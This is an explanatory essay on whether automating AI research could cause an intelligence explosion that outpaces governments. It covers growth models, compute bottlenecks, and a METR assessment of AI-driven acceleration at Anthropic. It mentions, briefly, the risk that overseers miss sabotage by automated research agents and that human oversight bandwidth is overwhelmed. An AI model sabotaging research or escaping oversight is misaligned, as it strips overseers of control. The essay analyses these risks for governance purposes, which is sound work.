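# Automated AI research, the slowness of governance, and the case for a separate hazard category

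## The argument from speed and the terms it uses

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do: having ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Part of this has already happened. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Some researchers, companies and lawmakers fear that the trend will make AI progress too fast for governments to react to. They conclude that governments should regulate research automation as a separate hazard, in addition to the weapons, cyberattacks or accidents it may lead to. Others doubt that progress will accelerate this way, or that such rules would help.

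*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI research tasks by the two jobs that drive the work at most leading companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, look for bugs and assemble data. In accounts given at the July 2025 workshop behind the report, AI was most useful for engineering. One company employee described using internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments (simulated tasks on which future models train), far more than he could have built alone. Full automation would require AI systems to choose the research direction as well. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for that judgement or for generating ideas, and they thought that much of the evidence might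 appear only shortly before full automation.

The companies in question, known in the field as frontier companies, are the few that train the most capable current models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The term has no precise boundary. Chan and colleagues suggest that the strictest duties should fall on companies whose systems lead, or pass a set level, at AI research in particular.

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model within the company, often before any public release. Research automation happens during internal deployment, mostly out of public view. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) found that the American and British government testing institutes assessed models only before external release and had no means of tracking models in internal use. More than a year later, Chan and colleagues found that mandatory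 reporting rules still either covered internal research use poorly or failed to specify what a company must report.

### The premises

Advocates put the argument in various ways. As a list of premises it runs like this:

1. Automating AI research could multiply the pace of AI progress.
2. Legislatures, regulators, evaluators and diplomats run on calendar time and will not speed up in proportion.
3. Serious or irreversible harm could fall in the gap.
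4. Rules that wait for a particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, or for a public release, would act too late.

Therefore governments should regulate research automation directly.

The hope or fear in premise 1 comes from recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. If this loop compressed years of advances into months or less, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

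Simple arithmetic shows how the first three premises are connected. The speed-up factor *s* is the pace of AI progress divided by the pace in some earlier period, so at a factor of 2, one year brings two years of progress at the old pace. An institution's response time *T* is the calendar time it needs to notice a change, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. A dangerous capability that is *D* years away at the old pace arrives after *D/s* years, and the institution is in time only if *T* is smaller than that. Suppose a capability is six years away at the old pace and a law takes two years. At a factor of 2, the capability arrives after three years, and the law is ready. At a factor of 4, it arrives after eighteen months, and the law is six months late even though the legislature has worked as fast as before. If the legislature also doubled its speed, the law would take one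 year and be in time, which is why premise 2 has to include the words "in proportion".

These figures are invented, and a real acceleration would vary over time. But two years is a plausible response time. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices would take longer than that to prepare, even though companies would adopt them without legislation. The calculation also supports Chan and colleagues' recommendation that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

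Being late does not by itself hurt anyone, so premise 3 needs its own support. Chan and colleagues support it by contrasting digital and physical work. In cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI systems and roughly keep pace. In biology, defence would fall behind, because even if AI sped up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, the virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture, ship and inject the vaccine. Some participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe thought the dangerous side would face delays too, since systems good at AI research might need costly data and slow trial and error before they could do much in other fields. In that case, a company could automate its research completely and the outside world would still have some time to respond.

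Premise 4 is about the design of rules. A rule on biological weapons deals with one danger, but faster research would shorten the time for dealing with all of them, as Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. A rule that applies only from public release does not cover what happens before then. A reader could accept all this and still reject the conclusion, because governments might extend existing rules to cover internal use, or speed up their own procedures, without naming research automation as a separate hazard.

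### What a hazard category is

A hazard category is a class of danger that a law or safety policy names separately and gives its own thresholds and duties. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an early example from company policy, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and "model autonomy". Each had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing a model only if it scored high or lower.

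AI research fell under model autonomy, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive on outside servers, rather than having its own category. One way for a model to count as critical in that category was to be able to do AI research with full autonomy, for instance by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. OpenAI's reason, given in the same table, was that such a model could set off an intelligence explosion. In a footnote, the company added that a burst of capability gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react to them". These passages contain the first three premises in outline. They also contain a direct rule of the kind the conclusion calls for, since the critical level would have stopped further development because of what a model could do in research, before anyone came to harm.

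OpenAI also gave three reasons for wanting separate categories. Capabilities do not all rise at the same rate, so an increase in any one of them should be enough to trigger duties. Specialists can build better tests for a single field. Measures tailored to one danger may spare a company broader, more disruptive ones. The company conceded that its categories overlapped and that it had grouped some risks for convenience. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reduced the four categories to three.

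### Older versions of the problem

The idea of the loop is much older. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. Good started from a machine superior to people at everything, whereas the argument from speed needs only systems that are good at AI research. It also considers how quickly the institutions that would have to respond can act.

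Lawyers had already been watching the speed of governance for other reasons. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the name "pacing problem" for technology moving faster than governance and regulation. He explains it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), where the examples are autonomous cars, 3D printing and blockchain. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) uses the writer Larry Downes's 2009 wording, that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. If that is right, a gap opens even when nobody automates research, and automating research would widen it.

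David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, had already described a worse version in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". Applied to AI research, this means that a government that waits for proof of an intelligence explosion may get it too late to do much, while a government that acts now may burden useful work to prevent something that would never have happened.

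The dilemma is less disabling in practice than it sounds, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but the controls did catch up. The article counts such delayed control as a success only where the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Premise 3 amounts to the claim that AI may not meet that condition.

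The same article sorts risks by how well societies have managed them, and research automation has features of both the easier and the harder kind. Societies have done comparatively well with risks from scientific research and from nuclear power, where a few technically competent organisations run a small number of facilities that regulators can watch. Frontier companies and their data centres are somewhat similar. But AI also resembles the risks that societies have struggled with, which include newly identified causes of harm and diffuse, weakly defined capabilities.

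### Three supporting claims, and the two camps

Three specific claims support the argument. Even with good tools, people can check only a limited amount of AI-produced work in a given time (their oversight bandwidth), and automated research could produce far more. Researchers who stop doing the work themselves could lose the understanding they need to find and fix its faults. The decision window, the time between the first reliable warning and the loss of the main options, could become too short for governments to act.

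Only the last of these depends on acceleration. Clymer and colleagues separate the risks of automating research from the risks of rapid improvement, and note that the dangerous kind of rapid improvement may never happen. Even at the present pace of progress, competition could lead companies to hand most of their research to AI agents, and people could then miss accidents, misuse or sabotage. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are particularly concerned with the decision window. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they picture a century of technological progress in a few years, with consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions following in rapid succession.

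Some of the people making the argument are also building the systems they warn about. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others. Pachocki has predicted a fully automated research system by 2028, and in May 2026 Clark gave a 60% probability to AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Lermen (2026), who collects these forecasts, reminds readers that they come from commercial laboratories. A company gains from looking close to a breakthrough, but it is less obvious what it gains from inviting auditors in, one of the measures Chan and colleagues propose. Support also comes from outside the companies. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or other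 AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance.

Many of the sceptics reject premise 1. In the Transformer article, Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, argues that automating the research effort alone would not drive enormous progress, because computing power would run short. The Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan expects the need for real-world data to limit the speed of progress. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues report on, some observers compared AI research tools to spreadsheets replacing paper. Each camp there could explain away the other's evidence, because they disagreed about whether bottlenecks were permanent or were software problems that somebody would soon fix.

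Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found the academics among them more sceptical of explosive growth. Opinion divided differently over remedies, with interviewees split over regulatory red lines but almost all in favour of transparency. Chan and colleagues themselves raise objections to both the premises and the remedy. AI systems might also speed up safety research and the work of government, which would weaken premise 2. A badly written power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

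## How automated research could turn years of progress into months

Premise 1, that automating AI research could multiply the pace of AI progress, rests on recursive self-improvement. AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce makes AI systems better and cheaper to run, and those systems add to the workforce again. This loop has already operated on a small scale. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that looks for better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). A 1% saving is too small to turn years of progress into months, but the argument is about what the loop could do once AI systems can carry out all or nearly all of the research.

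### From more researchers to better software

Chan and colleagues estimate how large the workforce could be at that point. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens count as one researcher's working day, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. If the token figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the number could be as low as 2 million or as high as 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's, and that none is used to serve customers.

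Software improvements enlarge the automated workforce without new machines. An improved system might do the same work with half the compute, which lets a company run twice as many copies, or it might do better work with the same compute. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, efficiency gains at their current pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

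Better chips would enlarge the workforce too, but manufacturing them and building data centres to hold them takes years. A company can use a software improvement in its own research almost at once. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining (the long first stage of a model's training) takes months, and improving a scaffold (the program around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) can take seconds.

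Most analyses therefore examine whether software progress alone could drive an intelligence explosion with hardware held fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as a deliberately hard test, because companies would in fact keep buying chips.

### When progress accelerates

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because they find the easy improvements first. A model from the economics of growth weighs the two effects against each other. Let *A* stand for the level of software, for instance how much useful work a system does with a given amount of compute, and let *E* stand for research labour. Then, with *c* a constant:

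growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate of software. Duplicated work or poor coordination lowers λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

As long as people do the research, *E* grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, on fixed hardware, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient supports twice as many automated researchers. Substituting *A* for *E* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each improvement speeds up the next if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows as the ideas run out. The value of *r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total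 research effort.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill measured input by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language modelling. They measured output with existing estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. Their central values of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals across the three fields stretch from 0.4 to 3.2, and only the one for language models lies wholly above 1.

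Ho and Whitfill doubt their own input data. Their count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe much to work in computer vision. Including slower-growing academic research would probably raise *r*. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from larger machines, which would make the estimate of *r* too high.

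Chan and colleagues convert these estimates into calendar time. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. After about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months in total, progress is ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

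This calculation starts at full automation and ignores limits on compute and data. It also assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it does today, although progress would be faster once the equivalent of millions of researchers had joined a few thousand people.

The 17-month figure changes considerably with different inputs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, a figure Forethought quotes. Starting from a doubling time of 8 months, the pace takes about 31 months to rise tenfold. The value of 1.40 for λ is also doubtful, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the growth rate, whereas growth theory normally limits λ to 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio *r* is more reliable than the two exponents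 used to calculate it. Shrinking both exponents in proportion until λ equals 1 leaves *r* unchanged and lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

None of these changes lengthens the timeline from months to decades. A value of *r* below 1 would weaken the argument much more, because any initial speed-up would then fade.

### Diminishing returns

Since β already allows for ideas getting harder to find, the dispute is about how strong the effect is and how long *r* could stay above 1. The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish are caught first. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad cites American drug approvals, which fell from over forty per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive. On this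 view, handing the work to AI systems would not help, because ideas get harder to find whoever does the research.

The chip example supports both sides. The industry kept doubling chip capacity for four decades, even as research productivity fell, because it kept adding people and money. Those who expect an explosion claim that in AI research, the AI systems it produces would supply the extra labour.

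Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long rapid growth can last. The paper disputes the idea that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would require rapid growth to continue through a great many cycles. Rapid growth often stops. In a model published in 1960, extrapolating world population growth gave an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as the size of transistors, which are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chan and colleagues accept that such limits must eventually push *r* below 1.

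Their own result requires much less room for improvement, however. It needs 8.5 doublings, which would make software about 360 times better and take a little over three years at today's pace. A lack of ideas would prevent the tenfold acceleration only if ideas ran out, or became much harder to find, before software had improved that much.

Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing resources behind it. Exponential increases in compute have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. Ord shows that this comparison depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, so when a player's rating rises linearly, those odds rise exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring intelligence.

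The *r* model avoids the problem by counting workers instead of measuring intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But counting workers can also overstate progress. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would achieve little.

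The argument from speed does not need the extreme version that Thorstad attacks. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but still finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

### Compute and data

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a million automated researchers had to share the machines that a thousand people use now, most of them might have little to do. The severity of this shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute, for instance by choosing their experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, neither input can easily replace the other, and progress soon reaches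 a ceiling if only labour increases.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee, the easier it must have been to substitute compute for labour. The estimate was 2.58, high enough for a software explosion to be possible.

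Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to reflect that companies training larger models may need larger experiments. They measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, meaning training runs close in size to those of the largest current models. On that measure, σ fell to about zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms do not help either, because they make the compute for experiments and the compute for frontier training go further by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

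The data are insufficient to determine which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to all the other observations. When they recalculated the price of compute as a check, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold.

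The practical question is how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier size were reliable, the compute for one frontier run would be enough for a thousand of them. A fixed advantage of that kind would raise the limit on progress but not remove it, so extrapolation would have to keep improving to sustain the loop. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, gives a reason for doubt: the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale are roughly the ones that need the most compute to find and validate.

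Ho and Whitfill also consider a middle case with σ equal to 1. They put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, so if only labour grows, the effective value of *r* is a third of the original estimate, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the loop fades. Another method gives a low figure even before this correction. They estimate that at OpenAI after 2022, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency about threefold, which implies an *r* of just under 1. Whitfill co-wrote both papers, so the favourable estimates of *r* and much of the case against relying on them come from the same small group.

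This is the strongest evidence against an explosion from software alone, but it counts less against the more modest claim that automation would multiply the pace of progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a standard formula in which labour and compute are mild complements, so that even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers could speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That ceiling is three times the acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate. If σ were near zero, there would be hardly any speed-up.

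Compute would not stay fixed either. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research fields that feed one another, along with an economy that spends part of its growing output on research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. The infinite growth is not a literal forecast, but the result suggests that acceleration through hardware and the wider economy would take years, rather than the months suggested for software. Two of the four economists, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

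Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having models attempt problems, checking the answers by computer, and training the models on the successes. This method suits much of AI research because an AI agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less because tests there are slower and noisier, which is consistent with some workshop participants' expectation that other abilities would lag behind AI research.

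### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI systems can do 90% of research tasks and people must do the rest. If every project needs every task, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. Even if the other tasks took no time, research would go only ten times faster. Thorstad makes the same point about the steps of an algorithm.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a general formula for this ceiling. Let α be the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and let σ now measure how easily one research task can substitute for another. If σ is below 1, research capacity cannot exceed the human-only level multiplied by 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), even with unlimited compute. The table shows a few cases.

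| Share of tasks automated | No substitution between tasks (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Automating the last few per cent of research matters more than automating everything before it. Automating half of the work speeds up research only a little, however many AI copies a company runs, while going from 90% to 99% raises the limit on research speed at least tenfold. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, because the limit keeps rising before the growing AI workforce reaches it.

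In the model in Jones (2025), which covers fields from cancer treatment to software design, the speed of research likewise depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks in AI research would stay difficult or how much these bottlenecks would slow the rest. If choosing a research direction stayed difficult, companies could automate nearly all of the engineering and still have to wait for people to choose one.

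### Long training runs

Chan and colleagues' calculation treats improvement as continuous. If its series of ever-shorter doublings continued beyond 17 months, it would reach infinity at about 19 months, so the model must fail before then. Ord looks for the point of failure in the time each cycle of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time.

In a 1985 thought experiment, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined digital researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But this result depends on the intervals shrinking towards zero. Ord proves that if there is any minimum time per cycle, growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date, no matter how much each cycle adds, though it can still be faster than exponential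 for a while.

There is probably a minimum time this progress would take, because frontier training runs can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, software would double about every two weeks, or six to seven times during a three-month run. If companies had to train every new generation from scratch, each one would have to be about a hundred times better than the last to keep up that pace. They could instead improve an existing model after its main training, or use efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far these options could go.

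In Ord's own picture, progress begins at the speed of human research, accelerates as automation shortens the research cycle, settles into a much faster but steady exponential once the cycle can shrink no further, and levels off as the technology approaches its limits. He warns that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period. For example, if monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same way, progress would never reach infinity, even though the early measurements would suggest it was heading there. The same caution applies to *r*, which Ho and Whitfill estimated from past human research.

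Long training cycles are a good reason to reject infinite growth, but they give little reason to expect a manageable pace. As Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

### Converting a delay into progress

The calculations behind the first three premises used a constant speed-up factor, so the progress made during a delay was the length of the delay multiplied by the factor. For example, three years at a factor of 2 bring six years of progress at the earlier pace. When the factor changes over time, the progress is the integral of the factor, *s*(*t*), over the delay. If the factor rises exponentially from 1 to 10 over 18 months, the integral is 1.5 × (10 − 1)/ln 10, or about 5.9 years. The factors in these examples are illustrative and are not forecasts.

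| Path of the speed-up factor | Calendar time | Progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2 | 3 years | 6 years |
| Constant at 10 | 1 year | 10 years |
| Exponential rise from 1 to 10 | 18 months | about 5.9 years |
| Rise from 1 to 10 in the *r* model | about 17 months | about 3.2 years |

The figure for the *r* model is its 8.5 doublings multiplied by the 4.5 months each would take at today's pace. It covers only software, so if hardware kept improving at its old rate, AI progress as a whole would accelerate by less than the factor.

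The *r* model also takes nearly as long as the exponential path to reach a factor of 10, but it produces only slightly more than half as much progress along the way because most of its acceleration comes at the end. Halfway through, the factor is about 1.8, compared with 3.2 on the exponential path. Nine months after full automation, and only eight months before reaching the tenfold pace, software would still be improving less than twice as fast as it does today.

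## How much faster AI research already runs

The calculations about an intelligence explosion start from full automation, which no company has reached. But partial automation may already be speeding up research. In the autumn of 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, tried to measure any speedup at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI is the main reason.

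### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw performance data for unreleased models, though Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

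The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
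| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical noise. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores are the better guide.

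METR was more confident in ruling out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, because compute had not grown faster than before. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors probably played a part when the pace first picked up in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines the two estimates into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. This figure is consistent with AI supplying 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

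Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and said that such details could help other developers go faster. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR also wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can see the benchmark trend, but for its cause they have to rely on the judgement of a small team. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the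 team's members did not fully agree.

METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Even so, METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

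### Why researchers must be going much more than twice as fast

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by a good deal more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only the public version. The argument has three steps.

The first step is to separate software progress from growth in compute. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by its compute multipliers, which are software improvements that make the same compute go further. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose compute and software each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from software, three times as much as before. If software used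 to contribute twice as much as compute, it would need to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3, because the size of the doubling and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step brings in the compute for experiments, which does not grow just because researchers work faster. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in the form that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

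pace of software progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays the same, the pace of software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a pace 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the figure may now be about 10.

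A tenfold speed-up in this sense is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. That is much more than each would gain from nine assistants, who would get in one another's way. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, though it is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally.

The result depends heavily on the second step. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for compute, the labour required is the cube of the software speed-up instead of the square. The table applies both versions to three estimates of the overall speed-up, on the assumption that compute and software used to contribute equally to progress. It leaves out Cotra's third step.

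| Overall speed-up | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up, equal weights | Labour speed-up, compute weighted two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |

Even in the most cautious row, researchers work more than three times as fast, so the general point holds. The figure of 27 is hard to believe because it is more than twice what Anthropic's own staff claim. If compute matters enough to produce that figure, either the overall speed-up is smaller than 2 or something besides AI labour produced part of it.

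Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute limits research, but still thinks that a shortage of compute could slow progress later.

### Whether AI caused it

Cotra's steps apply only to the part of the acceleration that AI caused. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes that the pseudonymous nostalgebraist began in 2024, suggests reinforcement learning as another cause. This method trains reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. When OpenAI introduced such models in 2024, the best models on the public version of the index began improving about twice as fast. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same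 kind of training a year later.

METR partly agrees. It accepts that other factors helped start the acceleration, but claims that it is mostly AI that sustains the pace now. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this claim. The public trend cannot settle the matter. Scores would rise steadily at the new rate if a new training method caused the change, but they might also rise steadily if AI labour caused it, because growing help from AI could offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

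Another possibility is that progress made a single large jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its earlier Opus line. Mowshowitz concedes that, on the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued as before. The scores of unreleased models count against that, since including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found a good fit for a jump with Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which still implies some acceleration but less than a doubling.

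The faster progress matters even if AI labour did not cause it. Davidson points out that ordinary research must in that case have become more productive, for instance because reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. That would be evidence for higher returns to research effort, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely once AI systems take over the work.

### What the companies report

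By Anthropic's own published measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March to 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Such a rise in five months is striking, but it measures the share of work Claude leads, not how fast research runs. If Claude's part took no time but every project still had to wait for the 74% that people lead, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, unless Claude also helped people with their part. The share also depends on what counts as leading and on how the company weighs large projects against small ones. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. For that to happen, the last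 tasks would have to be about as easy to hand over as the first.

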